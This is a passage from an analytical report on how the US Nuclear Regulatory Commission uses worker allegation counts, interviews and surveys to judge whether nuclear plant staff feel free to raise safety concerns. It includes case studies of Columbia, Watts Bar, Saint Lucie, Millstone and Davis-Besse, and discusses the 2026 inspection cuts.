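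Vogtle's 2020 figures also test a warning sign from the previous section. Allegations to the NRC rose that year while concerns raised with the company's own program fell slightly. NRC staff acknowledged that a decline in internal concerns sometimes indicates a weakening environment. Two allegations about one contractor's department proved correct that year, but when inspectors visited in December, everyone they interviewed was willing to raise nuclear safety concerns. The changing ratio was thus consistent with a local problem but didn't indicate one across the site. The pandemic complicates the comparison, because the internal program's staff were away from the site for part of the year and took concerns by telephone and through drop boxes.

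### How firm the verdicts are

A verdict of "healthy" or "chilled" is a judgement based on interviews, documents and the NRC's inquiries into individual allegations. It can depend on when inspectors visit and whom they ask.

NRC staff reached opposite conclusions about Columbia in two consecutive years, although the number of allegations was almost the same. In May 2021, workers at the plant failed to follow procedures for a job on reactor piping, and several colleagues took in airborne radioactive material. Allegations rose from 3 in 2021 to 11 in 2022, many of them about health physics, the department responsible for radiation protection. NRC staff attributed the rise to the accident and the enforcement action that followed, and did not believe that the environment for raising concerns was weakening.

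However, the most recent full inspection of Columbia's work environment was in mid-2021, and staff admitted that it could not account for the months that followed. The company was also trying to improve morale and the environment for raising concerns in its health physics department. In its report on 2023, the NRC said the department had had a chilled work environment, which the company had since corrected. The earlier verdict may therefore have been too favourable, although the report does not give the date the problem was discovered.

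In September 2023 inspectors held 12 group interviews with about 60 people at Columbia and found that operations now had a chilled work environment. Operations staff feared that senior managers might act against them if the managers disliked a concern, how someone expressed it, or the channel the person chose. The total number of allegations had risen only from 11 to 13, which gave little indication that the trouble had appeared in another part of the plant.

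At River Bend, a single-reactor plant in Louisiana, inspectors interviewed 54 people in November 2023, and all of them said they would raise safety concerns through the normal channels. Yet earlier that year, three concerns about a chilling effect among a contractor's workers replacing tubes in the plant's main condenser had proved correct. The company confirmed the chilling effect, and both it and the contractor took corrective action. Allegations had fallen after the first quarter, which included a planned maintenance shutdown. Interviews months after such a project may miss the people who were most afraid, because contractors often leave when the work ends.

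The evidence that the work environment was healthy was stronger at Turkey Point. Workers there had made two allegations that the health physics department was chilled. The company conducted an anonymous survey and interviewed 97% of the department, and NRC inspectors then did their own interviews. Both found a healthy environment. No further allegations came from the department. That alone would prove little, but the survey and interviews make it less likely that workers were staying silent out of fear.

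In 2016 the NRC issued a letter about a chilled environment in the operations department at Watts Bar. TVA claimed the problem was confined to that department. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* disputed this, citing a 2017 report by TVA's own inspector general. The NRC's initial finding was correct but too narrow, and in 2018 the agency extended its letter to radiation protection.

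Allegation counts fell after peaks at both healthy and chilled sites, so a later fall does not by itself confirm that a company has solved its problem. Between 2023 and 2025, allegations fell from 10 to 5 at River Bend and from 13 to 8 at Columbia, but they also fell from 11 to 3 at Watts Bar, which the NRC had judged healthy. Plants chosen because they had an exceptionally high count in one year will tend to have lower counts later, even if nobody changes anything. The fall from 20 to 2 at Saint Lucie is encouraging mainly because inspectors had also gone back to interview the operators.

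The share of allegations that prove correct might help distinguish chilled sites from healthy ones. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* lists none of the 2024 allegations from Quad Cities as substantiated. Columbia had one substantiated allegation from 2022 and four from 2023, the year inspectors found a chilled work environment in operations. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists eight for River Bend in 2023, seven for Saint Lucie in 2024 and three for Watts Bar in 2023.

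In the three cases with a chilled work environment, substantiated allegations equalled about 80% of the onsite allegations received at River Bend, 35% at Saint Lucie and 31% at Columbia in 2023. In the cases with favourable verdicts, the figures were about 27% at Watts Bar, 9% at Columbia in 2022 and zero at Quad Cities. The percentages are approximate because the substantiated figures can include allegations from people outside the plant.

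This ordering is weaker evidence than it looks. One more substantiated allegation would have put Watts Bar above Saint Lucie. River Bend's figure is high in large part because the company failed to end site access for a small group of workers who had changed employers, a single mistake that led to several allegations. The measure is also partly circular, since an allegation that a department is chilled counts as substantiated once inspectors agree. Finally, the NRC takes months to decide whether allegations are true, so the percentage is of little use as an early warning.

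### Problems at plants with ordinary counts

Some plants had problems with their work environment in years when their allegation counts were too low to attract attention. In August 2023 the NRC carried out a special follow-up inspection at Quad Cities, using a procedure for concerns about whether staff feel free to speak up, and made findings that the company had to address. The plant received only three onsite allegations that year (four in the figures published at the time), far below its limit of 9. The following year it received 11 allegations, and inspectors judged the environment adequate.

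Something similar happened at Watts Bar. In 2022 NRC inspectors identified problems with the work environment in the chemistry department. That year the whole site had six onsite allegations. In 2023 inspectors found that the company's corrective actions appeared to have worked, but allegations rose to 11 that year and NRC staff flagged the site.

At both plants, the count was low when inspectors were concerned and high after conditions had apparently improved. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and the available accounts do not show that workers throughout either plant were reluctant to raise concerns in the earlier year. But counts would follow this sequence if workers became more willing to report once the problem had eased. Inspectors' visits may also have raised the later counts by reminding staff that they could contact the NRC. Regulators who responded only to high counts would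 turn their attention to such plants a year too late.

Watts Bar had also been below the limit in 2020, with six allegations, while the 2016 chilling effect letter was still open. This omission is less serious because the NRC was already monitoring the plant closely, and it closed the letter in early 2021 after deciding that TVA had met all its conditions.

The screening rule covers only power reactor sites, so it could not have singled out the Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute, a military laboratory with a small research reactor. The NRC sent the institute a chilling effect letter in March 2020. An inspection in August 2018 had first revealed the problem, and a second in spring 2019 found that management's remedies had not worked. The NRC does not publish individual counts for most small users of radioactive material, because an employer with few staff could more easily work out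 who had complained.

Timing limits the rule's usefulness at large plants as well. The comparison requires a full year's figures, but the NRC responds to allegations as they arrive and routinely inspects plants throughout the year. Inspectors had found the chilled operations department at Columbia by September 2023. At Saint Lucie, they were already reviewing the company's corrective actions in December 2024, before the year's count was complete. At both plants, the annual screening flagged a problem that the NRC had already found by reading the allegations and talking to workers.

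## How the NRC assesses the work environment and when a count triggers action

No number of allegations obliges the NRC to act against a company. In 1997 the agency proposed a more formal system, with a list of indicators and remedies, but it withdrew the proposal a year later. It now relies mainly on interviews with workers and uses allegation counts to help decide where to hold them.

### The review of four plants in 1997

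In October 1996, NRC staff identified the five plants with the most allegations that year. One was Millstone in Connecticut, which the agency was already watching closely. The NRC's acting executive director reported on the other four in *Followup to the Annual Report on Allegations and Responses to Recommendations* (Thompson, 1997).

| Plant | Allegations, fiscal 1992 | Allegations, fiscal 1996 | Events at the plant | NRC's next step |
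|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts Bar | 64 | 32 | Construction ended and contractors left | Keep monitoring |
| Salem | 4 | 37 | Job cuts and new managers | Keep monitoring |
| San Onofre | 4 | 27 | 190 compulsory redundancies and a union dispute | Keep monitoring |
| Saint Lucie | 8 | 44 | 13% fewer staff, equipment problems and new managers | Meet the company |

Each plant had gone through changes that could have altered the count without making anyone more afraid, but those changes did not rule out a real problem. Allegations about Salem almost tripled in one year while the company was cutting jobs and its new managers were demanding higher standards. In December 1996 the NRC also fined the company $80,000 for discriminating against staff in 1993 and 1994.

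The evidence about Saint Lucie was mixed too. Allegations there had also nearly tripled in a year, but harassment complaints had not risen to match. Inspectors who visited in May 1996 judged the employee concerns program effective and found that workers were not afraid to use it, although some doubted that it would protect their identities. An employee later took a concern about emergency planning to the NRC to get a timely answer. Thompson conceded that this did not fit well with the inspectors' favourable view.

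Staff concluded that they could not determine the causes from the counts. They proposed that in future they would start with plants whose counts exceeded some multiple of the mean, then examine who had made the allegations, which departments the allegations concerned, and how many concerns the company itself had received. The mean in fiscal 1996 was 10 allegations per site, and six sites had more than twice that. The NRC's current median rule works similarly.

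An independent group that had reviewed the NRC's handling of allegations at Millstone wanted the agency to develop indicators of employees' trust in their managers. NRC staff replied that they could track how often workers used the company's and the NRC's programs, but did not believe anyone could measure trust quantitatively.

### The proposed indicators

In February 1997, the NRC asked for comments on a standard approach in *Safety-Conscious Work Environment* (1997). It described the attributes of a good work environment: managers who give employees confidence to raise concerns, a clear policy that safety overrides production and schedules, a strong and independent quality assurance organisation, training that encourages a positive attitude to safety, and a questioning, careful approach at every level. It then listed possible signs that the environment was getting worse:

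- a finding by the Department of Labor or NRC investigators that an employer had discriminated against staff for protected activity;
- in particular, a finding that an employee faced a hostile work environment or that senior managers took part in the discrimination;
- a significant rise, or a persistently high number, of complaints to the NRC about harassment and intimidation;
- a significant rise, or a persistently high number, of technical allegations to the NRC, especially if employees made little or declining use of the company's own channels;
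- other evidence that the company's programs for handling concerns were ineffective.

The last item covered slow or missing feedback, breaches of confidentiality, poor follow-up on concerns or quality assurance findings, and a general failure to identify safety issues. It also included repeated or wilful violations, cost-cutting at the expense of safety, and poor communication within or between groups.

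None of the indicators had a numerical threshold. The NRC warned that any one of them could be ambiguous and said senior managers should consider them together. It also warned against taking a good operating record as proof of a healthy work environment, because operational problems may appear only later.

If the NRC decided that a company had failed to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, it could order the company to set up an employee concerns program, commission an independent survey or accept an independent oversight group. It could also impose a *holding period*, under which an employee who complained of retaliation would keep their pay and benefits while the company investigated and for two weeks after its decision. If the employee went to the Department of Labor within that time, payments would continue until the department's initial finding. The purpose was to avoid frightening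 other employees, who might otherwise see a colleague lose their income before anyone had decided the case.

The NRC asked whether to put this system into a regulation, its enforcement policy or a separate policy statement. It also raised the possibility of requiring holding periods and regular surveys at every plant. That would have produced survey data from plants with no known problem, but well-run companies would have had to pay for it too.

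### Why the NRC withdrew the proposal

The NRC received 31 comments, which it summarised in *Safety-Conscious Work Environment; Withdrawal of Proposal* (1998). Almost all commenters thought the NRC's existing powers were sufficient. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, called the plan an "unjustified radical departure from existing policy". It argued that the indicators would lead to subjective evaluations and that the NRC had no authority to impose a holding period. Illinois's nuclear safety department preferred less formal guidance.

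The Union of Concerned Scientists also opposed the plan, despite often criticising the industry. It thought the 1996 policy statement would be enough if the NRC enforced its existing rules rigorously and consistently. One local branch of the electrical workers' union supported the plan because it considered the existing rules inadequate. Cheney & Associates thought the plan was too similar to earlier efforts that had failed. It wanted the NRC to certify workers' ability to recognise safety problems and to make it a crime not to report one.

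Writing for four utilities, the law firm Winston & Strawn (1997) made the industry's case in more detail. It pointed out that heavy use of an employee concerns program could mean either that supervisors were failing to resolve problems or that workers felt free to raise them. It also objected that nobody had shown surveys to be reliable, and that the NRC would be regulating employees' perceptions instead of employers' conduct.

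The firm imagined a control room operator who performs badly, refuses remedial training and, in the argument that follows, accuses his supervisor of doing his own job badly. The supervisor fires him, and colleagues who don't know about his poor performance conclude that the supervisor overreacted. A manager who feared enforcement action over such perceptions might keep an unsafe operator in the job, so the rule could make the plant less safe.

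This is a good argument against penalising a company for one misunderstood dismissal. It is a weaker argument for ignoring perceptions, because people who wrongly believe they will be punished still keep quiet. The NRC had also proposed to look at the whole pattern rather than single events, although its draft gave it wide discretion to decide when a pattern existed.

Winston & Strawn also noted that staff had reviewed four plants with many allegations and found no need for regulatory action beyond discussions with one company. But staff had said their data could not show the state of the work environment, so their decision to wait was not evidence that it was healthy.

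In February 1998 the NRC withdrew the proposal. It agreed that each case needed a flexible response and that it already had the necessary tools. It decided not to require holding periods, partly because of legal doubts and the risk that employees would abuse them, but still encouraged companies to use them voluntarily. It also said that many commenters had mistaken its indicators for fixed tests. The agency planned to keep watching for adverse trends, since intervening early would take less effort than repairing a deteriorated work environment.

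### The choice between surveys and interviews

The withdrawal left open how the NRC should look for those trends. In July 1998, Joseph Callan, then the NRC's executive director, gave the Commission five options, as well as the possibility of ending independent assessments altogether, in *Proposed Options for Assessing a Licensee's Safety Conscious Work Environment* (Callan, 1998).

| Option | Estimated cost to the NRC |
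|---|---|
| Continue case by case, with better guidance and training | Within the existing budget |
| Write guidelines for companies' own surveys | Up to one staff-year |
| Adopt or develop a standard survey for companies to use | If developed from scratch, up to one staff-year and $500,000, then one staff-month a year |
| Have the NRC conduct the standard survey itself | The same development cost, then eight staff-months a year |
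| Write a new procedure for interviewing workers on site | Up to one staff-year, plus training |
| Stop assessing work environments independently | Small savings |

Callan acknowledged weaknesses in the existing approach. Staff could only interview people, and only after something had prompted them to, so they were unlikely to notice a gradual decline. They could not properly judge a company's survey without knowing how the company had designed and conducted it. If a worker said that people were afraid but gave few details and did not want the NRC to contact the company, the agency would take no further action.

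Regular surveys by the NRC would have addressed most of these weaknesses. They would have shown trends, and workers who distrusted their employer might have answered them. Callan nevertheless recommended that the NRC continue to assess the work environment case by case, with better guidance and training. Staff had not consistently followed the existing guidance, partly because the work environment was covered by a policy statement rather than a requirement. Callan also asked the Commission to consider stopping the assessments altogether, given the agency's tight budget and the comments it had received.

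The commissioners split two to one, according to the *Commission Voting Record* (1998). Shirley Jackson, who chaired the Commission, and Edward McGaffigan chose to continue the case-by-case approach. Nils Diaz preferred to end independent assessments. The NRC later issued a separate procedure for following up concerns about the work environment, procedure 93100, *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (August 2011).

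### How inspectors conduct interviews

The NRC's main instructions for routine assessments are in procedure 71152, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026). Inspectors first review the available evidence, including allegation data, the company's survey results, records of its employee concerns program and the views of the resident inspectors. They use it to decide which parts of the plant to examine and how many people to talk to. The number of allegations can therefore affect an assessment before inspectors talk to any workers.

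Most interviewees should be employees who do not supervise others. They should come from a range of departments and include both newer and mid-career employees. Inspectors may also interview contractors who have worked at the site for at least six months. Inspectors can hold individual interviews, add questions about the work environment to other conversations, or use focus groups led by a trained inspector. Everyone in a focus group should be at the same supervisory level, since a worker might not criticise a manager who is in the room.

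The suggested questions cover more than fear of retaliation. Inspectors can ask:

- whether reporting problems is worth the time, and whether employees hear what happened afterwards;
- whether a supervisor has to approve an entry in the problem-reporting system;
- how managers react when a safety concern delays the schedule;
- whether employees trust the employee concerns program to keep their names confidential;
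- whether they know of anyone who met a negative reaction after raising a safety issue;
- whether their views have changed over the past one or two years.

These questions help inspectors distinguish fear from other reasons for silence. Employees may keep a concern to themselves because they already work too much overtime and a report would create more work, or because the company did not fix earlier problems.

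In a follow-up under procedure 93100, inspectors look more closely at the groups where they suspect trouble. The NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021), a draft revision of the 2021 procedure, keeps that procedure's focus groups of 8 to 12 randomly chosen people from the same work group. In the draft, inspectors choose the participants from the site's organisation charts, so managers cannot send only contented employees. One inspector leads the discussion for about an hour while another takes notes. Inspectors also interview the employees who raised the original concern, their managers and the head of the employee concerns program.

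Inspectors may also watch how supervisors and employees interact at meetings and read the past 18 months of allegations, internal concerns and relevant problem reports. They do not name participants in their public report. Someone who wants the NRC to pursue a particular problem has to contact the inspectors separately, and the agency then handles the problem as an allegation. A follow-up inspection prompted partly by the allegation count can therefore increase that count.

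### What interviews can miss

According to the 2021 procedure and the draft, a sample of 10% to 20% of each work group is sufficient. Suppose 20 people in a department of 60 are afraid to raise concerns, and inspectors choose nine people at random. The chance that none of the nine is afraid is only about 2%. If only six people are afraid, the chance of missing all of them rises to about 36%. The method is therefore much better at detecting widespread fear than fear confined to one shift or a few people.

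That calculation assumes that frightened employees answer honestly. The group that reviewed Millstone concluded that employees "will not meaningfully respond to direct types of questioning". It advised inspectors not to report that a plant had no chilling effect while discrimination complaints were pending there. Staff agreed to add this advice to their guidance. The group also warned against dismissing one employee's experience of discrimination because many colleagues had no complaint.

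Interviews can also miss people because of where and when they take place, as happened during the routine inspection at Saint Lucie in 2024. The preference for contractors with at least six months at a site would exclude many who come for a short project, even though these workers may be especially reluctant to offend the company that hired them.

A company's own survey can reach far more people than interviews can, and inspectors compare its results with what they hear in interviews. However, the 2026 procedure directs them to focus on how the company responded to the results rather than on whether the survey method was sound. If the results look healthy because employees did not trust the survey enough to answer candidly, inspectors may have no response to examine. Callan identified much the same weakness in 1998.

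### From routine review to an order

When routine work suggests that managers are discouraging concerns or that employees are reluctant to raise them, inspectors consult their regional managers. The regional administrator, who heads the NRC's regional office, can then authorise a follow-up under procedure 93100. The draft revision would also allow an Allegation Review Board to recommend a follow-up, and would allow inspectors to return to a plant with a known problem until the company has resolved it. A follow-up normally takes 40 to 80 hours of inspection.

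An NRC review in March 2023 recommended extending procedure 93100 from the work environment to all aspects of safety culture. The reviewers wanted a tool that would encourage companies to act before their plants reached Column 3 of the Action Matrix, where the NRC supervises them more closely. Under the draft revision, inspectors could also examine areas such as decision-making or leadership if these seemed to be causing a plant's problems.

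If inspectors find that a work environment is chilled, the NRC may send a chilling effect letter. The letter lets the agency demand improvement without proving a violation. The company must then convince the NRC that it has dealt with the problem, which can take years, as it did at Watts Bar.

An order goes further because it legally binds the company. In October 1996 the NRC ordered Millstone's owner to accept independent oversight of how it handled employees' concerns, and Callan later reported that an outside party's survey there had given the agency some reassurance. The NRC can also issue an order after mediation to confirm the changes a company has agreed to make. It can impose fines when it finds discrimination or another violation.

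The NRC does not have to take these steps in sequence, and each depends on someone's judgement. A high count can lead to questions and an inspection, but the NRC bases a letter or an order on what it learns at the site.

### Why the work environment has no rating of its own

Under the Reactor Oversight Process, inspectors usually write findings about specific faults, such as a valve that a maintenance crew failed to repair. They also record whether the cause belongs to a *cross-cutting area*, where a weakness could affect many kinds of work at the plant. The three cross-cutting areas are human performance, finding and fixing problems, and the safety-conscious work environment.

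If related causes keep appearing, the NRC may identify a *cross-cutting theme*. A persistent theme can become a cross-cutting issue, which the agency raises in its assessment letter to the company and may follow up with an inspection. For the work environment, under the 2026 procedure, even one finding in 18 months is a warning sign if more than one person was affected. So is a chilling effect letter or serious enforcement action over discrimination. But a plant's position in the Action Matrix depends on colour-coded findings and performance indicators, so a chilled department does not by itself move it into a worse column.

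The NRC designed the Reactor Oversight Process partly to make ratings less subjective. Michael King, the NRC's executive director, writes in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that people had seen the previous system as inconsistent and lacking transparency. Performance indicators replaced much of that system. They use data that leave little room for interpretation, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns. Allegations are just as easy to count, but the NRC considered the count too ambiguous to use alone. An official threshold for allegations would also have given managers a stronger reason to discourage reports.

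In 2025 NRC staff planned to introduce new performance indicators as part of a wider review of the process. They abandoned a wholesale revision after industry representatives said the NRC already had access to the plant data it needed. The review then focused on reducing inspections.

The Commission has also made the cross-cutting information less detailed. *Staff Requirements*, from the Commission's secretary (Safford, 2026), records a January 2026 decision that inspectors should assign each finding only to a broad area. Previously, they also chose a narrower category, which for the work environment was the policy against retaliation, the independent channel for concerns or the free flow of information. Staff must now reconsider how many findings make a theme.

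### What changed in 2026

Before the 2026 cuts, the team inspection of how well a company finds and fixes problems had a wider scope. The October 2023 version of procedure 71152 required the team to cover the corrective action program, the use of lessons from other plants, the company's audits and self-assessments, and the environment for raising concerns (NRC, 2023). The inspection therefore guaranteed every plant a regular review of whether staff felt free to speak.

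In February 2026 King proposed to abolish the regular team inspection. Resident and regional inspectors would cover its subjects in smaller reviews during the year, and a regional office could still send a team if it suspected problems. On 25 March the Commission chose a compromise, set out in a memo from its acting secretary (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The team inspection would continue, but it would take place every three years, have two fewer members and cover only corrective action programs.

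The new version of procedure 71152 took effect on 1 May. In their slides *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, Obadina and Siwy of the NRC estimated the smaller team's effort at 105 to 121 hours per site. A further revision on 1 September reduced this to between 64 and 81 hours, enough for a one-week visit.

The work environment is now one of several subjects that inspectors may choose for their yearly follow-up reviews. They must complete at least seven of these reviews at each site, but none has to be about the work environment. The procedure's official objectives still include confirming that companies have a safety-conscious work environment. Resident inspectors continue their daily work, and the allegation program still operates. But a plant that attracts no particular attention could now go for years without inspectors systematically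 asking its staff whether they are afraid to raise safety concerns.

King's main argument for the reductions was that the industry's performance had improved. Events that brought plants closer to a serious accident had become about 60% less frequent in 25 years, and unplanned shutdowns since 2020 were roughly half as common as in the program's first five years. Congress and the president had also told the NRC to make oversight more efficient. On the team inspection, King noted that inspectors had made 972 findings under the problem-resolution procedure over ten years. Twelve were serious enough for a white rating, the first level above green, and none of the twelve came from the team inspections.

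These figures support reducing the technical part of the inspection, but they are a poor measure of how useful its interviews are. Inspectors can discover a chilled work environment without making a white finding. Fewer shutdowns don't show that staff are speaking freely either, since the NRC warned in 1997 that operational problems may appear only after the work environment has declined. However, the team that visited Saint Lucie in June 2024 missed the chilled department, and a targeted inspection found it. If regional offices respond quickly to allegations, they may learn more from targeted visits than from a fixed schedule.

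King also acknowledged several drawbacks. With fewer inspection hours, the NRC might be slower to notice the early causes of declining safety. Inspectors at different plants might use their greater freedom inconsistently, and people might take the smaller team inspection as a sign that the NRC considered the subject less important.

The Commission also raised the threshold for documenting minor faults, which may weaken the cross-cutting assessment. King expected the change to reduce the number of green findings, and fewer findings would give staff less evidence for identifying a theme. An NRC official formally objected to the new threshold, but the agency has not published the objection.

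The Commission asked staff to assess the combined effects of these and other regulatory changes and allowed them to adjust inspections again if safety performance declines significantly. Staff plan to finish their own review of the new program by December 2028, before the first three-year cycle of team inspections ends.

### The numerical warning signs

The September 2026 procedure gives two examples of allegation counts that should concern inspectors. One is a sudden increase that brings a plant's total to at least double the industry average for that year. The other is a total more than three times the average for at least two consecutive years. Unlike the median rule, these comparisons include all allegations about a plant, even those from outsiders, and do not adjust for its size.

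The 182 reactor allegations in 2023 averaged a little over three for each of the country's roughly 54 operating plants, so double the average was about 7 and triple was about 10. Columbia's 11 onsite allegations in 2022 and 13 in 2023 would have met the two-year test, and inspectors found a chilled department there in 2023. Saint Lucie's increase from 4 to 20 in 2024 would have met the test for a sudden rise. Watts Bar's increase from 6 to 11 in 2023 would also have met that test, but the NRC judged the work environment there healthy that year.

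The NRC lists both tests as examples for inspectors to consider when they review a plant's work environment. A regional office can decide to carry out this review because of a high count, but the review is now optional. Neither test automatically leads to an inspection, a letter or a lower rating.

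## Plants where concerns were suppressed before failures came to light

The NRC received only six allegations from onsite sources at Davis-Besse in Ohio between 1998 and 2001. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which holds the nuclear fuel. Fear of retaliation was a larger factor at Millstone and Watts Bar than at Davis-Besse.

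### Millstone

Used nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, so workers store it in a pool of water with its own cooling system. The licence for Millstone's Unit 1 required them to wait 150 hours before moving fuel to the pool. Lochbaum (2017) writes in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* that they often started earlier. They also routinely moved all the fuel at once, although the safety studies had assumed that only some of it would go into the pool. The full load gave off more heat than the cooling system was designed to handle. Many workers must have seen this, though they may not all have known that it broke the rules.

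Northeast Utilities (the plant's owner), an independent contractor and NRC inspectors each investigated why so many safety problems had built up, and all three concluded that workers feared retaliation if they reported them. The NRC also fined the company for retaliating against individual employees. But according to Lochbaum, the NRC knew about the refuelling practice and tolerated it until its own inspector general identified the violations. More allegations would not have helped unless the NRC had acted on them.

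Millstone ranked high for allegations in fiscal 1996, but that year included the plant's shutdown, so the ranking does not show whether the count was already high before the problems became public. In 1997 the NRC received 42 onsite allegations about Millstone, more than it received about any other plant except Saint Lucie.

Northeast Utilities shut down all three reactors in early 1996 and never restarted Unit 1. The NRC fined the company $2.1 million, a record at the time, and the cost of repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted it. In October 1996, the NRC also ordered the company to hire an independent firm to oversee its employee concerns program.

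Surveys were one measure of recovery. In 1997, 11% of the workforce knew of colleagues who would not take a concern to the program. Lochbaum takes this figure from Little Harbor Consultants, a firm that helped rebuild the work environment at Millstone. He does not say what percentage the NRC would have accepted.

The NRC evidently let the units restart before allegations had returned to a normal level. Unit 3 came back into service in 1998, when the plant still had 23 onsite allegations a year, and Unit 2 followed in 1999, when it had 22. The count then fell to 8 in 2000 and 2 in 2001, though a change of owners in mid-2001 may have affected the last figure.

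### What workers at Davis-Besse knew and reported

The cooling water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid. When the water leaks and evaporates, it leaves a crust of the acid that can corrode steel. Employees saw these deposits on the reactor lid for years, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), the working notes of a group that investigated the agency's own failures. The group had not yet checked all the facts in the notes.

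In 1996 an employee filed an internal problem report that described the danger from the acid. Workers cleaned about half of the lid that year. The report stayed open for about two years and became one of the ten oldest at the plant. Further reports in 1996, 1998 and 2000 mentioned brown deposits, a possible sign of rust. Acid also clogged the coolers that control the air temperature around the reactor. Workers had to clean them nine times in 1999, after several years when they needed no cleaning, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

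Employees at Davis-Besse did speak up, mostly inside the company. In a 2003 statement that Lochbaum quotes, the NRC contrasted the plant with Millstone, where workers had kept quiet out of fear, whereas Davis-Besse workers raised problems that managers left uncorrected for long periods. The task force's notes suggest that some people had reason to hesitate, since someone in engineering received a "closed door talking to" for filing a problem report. Several others helped clean the reactor lid without raising any concern.

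The NRC's senior inspector at the plant had seen one of the problem reports about the lid. But NRC staff believed that dry boric acid did not corrode steel, and nobody followed up.

Pressure to keep producing electricity contributed to the failure. Lochbaum writes that managers repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection to save money and restart the reactor quickly. According to the notes, the engineer responsible for the reactor's cooling system was upset that workers could not finish one cleaning because of the schedule. The plant had also lost 40% to 50% of its staff over ten years.

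In 2001 the NRC asked plants about cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor lid, where leaks can start. Between 12 and 16 people at Davis-Besse reviewed the company's reply, which still contained inaccurate information. The NRC allowed the plant to delay the shutdown needed to inspect the tubes. After seeing videos of the lid, three NRC staff voted to shut the reactor down, and between 10 and 13 voted to let it keep running.

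### Whether the allegation count gave a warning

The figures in the table come from the NRC's *Status of Allegation Program* for 2002. The medians for 1998 to 2000 are calculated from its list of 64 sites.

| Year | Davis-Besse | Median site | Millstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1 | 4 | 23 |
| 1999 | 3 | 4 | 22 |
| 2000 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2001 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2002 | 27 | 4 | 7 |

Davis-Besse was below the median in each of the four years before the discovery, but not by enough to stand out. Seven other sites had no onsite allegations in 2000, and 27 of the 64 sites had two or fewer in 2001. Even a plant that averaged three allegations a year would receive two or fewer in about 42% of years by chance. In 2001 Davis-Besse had the same count as Millstone, which had spent five years trying to regain its workers' trust.

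Workers found the hole at Davis-Besse on 5 March 2002. Two days later, the NRC's allegation adviser, Edward Baker, sent his annual report, *Status of Allegation Program*, to the agency's executive director. Baker (2002) singled out ten sites for the number of allegations they had in 2001, but not Davis-Besse. Under the rule at the time, staff reviewed any site with more than three times the median number of allegations, or more than twice the median if allegations had risen by at least half in a year. Davis-Besse had two allegations and would have needed at least seven to be reviewed. At six of the ten sites, staff found no pattern in the 2001 allegations.

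The NRC's other measures were also reassuring. The task force noted that the plant's performance indicators were all green and that the regional office considered it a good performer that was strong at finding and fixing problems. The task force found nothing in the allegations relevant to the corrosion or the cracks.

The ratio of external to internal reports would not have helped either. Employees filed many internal reports about boric acid and took almost nothing to the NRC, so the low ratio would have looked like trust in the company's own system. They may well have trusted it, or they may not have thought the deposits serious enough to report to the government. Either way, the weakness was in how the company handled the reports, which neither the ratio nor the allegation count measures.

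A rule that also flagged low counts would have picked out Davis-Besse in 2000, along with seven other sites. The age of unresolved reports and the number of times people reported the same fault, both in the plant's own records, would have been more informative.

The hole covered 20 to 30 square inches, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel liner that was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure. Workers found the hole by chance while repairing a cracked tube. GAO called it the most serious safety issue the industry had faced since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

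Allegations then rose to 27, the second-highest number in the country that year. Fourteen alleged discrimination, and the NRC closed ten of those because the workers had not established a *prima facie* case. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found weaknesses in its safety culture and said employees lacked confidence in its internal concerns program. The NRC also cited an act of discrimination from 2001, although it gave the violation its lowest severity level.

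The increase in allegations came too late to serve as a warning. Some of the new allegations may have been about problems that workers had previously kept from the NRC. The discovery and the long shutdown probably prompted others. Baker noted that allegations tend to rise during such shutdowns.

### How the NRC judged the recovery at Davis-Besse

The NRC kept the reactor shut while FirstEnergy worked through a restart checklist. One item required the company to show that its remedies for management failures were working. NRC (2004) reviewed these remedies and the company's methods for checking them, and found several weaknesses.

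| Measure | Scope | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by outside consultants | Survey of 661 people (80% of those at the plant), 88 interviews and more than 50 observed activities | FirstEnergy chose the interviewees |
| Colour ratings by managers | All 21 departments | Averaging the ratings could hide a serious problem |
| Surveys by the new employee concerns program | March and November 2003 | FirstEnergy did not enter the November results in its corrective action program until inspectors asked about them |
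| Review of proposed disciplinary action | Actions that could be retaliation or look like it | The reviewers interpreted this too narrowly and left out contractors |

Inspectors also interviewed 39 randomly chosen employees and 20 supervisors and managers. Their answers broadly agreed with the consultants' findings. By the end of 2003 the inspectors thought the safety culture had improved overall, but some managers still did not understand or accept what a safety-conscious work environment required.

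The new concerns program had replaced a weaker one run by an ombudsman. It received more concerns as the year went on, and the quality of its investigations improved. However, its staff examined each concern separately. They received more than ten concerns that workers were being discouraged from filing problem reports, and several about a chilled environment at a contractor, but substantiated none of them. Nobody asked why so many people were making the same complaint. The repetition was evidence of what employees believed, even if no single case could be proved.

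The NRC's clearest reason to wait was the November survey. Staff in operations, plant engineering and quality assurance answered some questions more negatively than they had in March, including questions about whether production came before safety. Maintenance staff's answers had also worsened, but less. FirstEnergy had reorganised operating shifts that month, and many people had been working long hours. The inspectors refused to recommend closing the checklist item until they understood the decline.

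The NRC allowed the plant to restart in March 2004, on condition that an independent firm assess its safety culture every year for at least five years. It also fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005. That year the company told the NRC that it would survey employees again after an inspection shutdown and remind them how to use the concerns program. According to an NRC fact sheet, the agency reviewed 20 independent assessments of the plant and was satisfied by 2009 that the company had dealt with its organisational problems.

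### Watts Bar

Several licensed control room operators at Watts Bar told the NRC that managers were basing decisions on schedules rather than safety. Someone also complained to the Office of the Inspector General (OIG) at TVA, the plant's owner, on 4 January 2016 about a chilled and hostile environment in operations. The TVA OIG's *Request for Final Action* (2017) records that the office investigated and passed information to the NRC.

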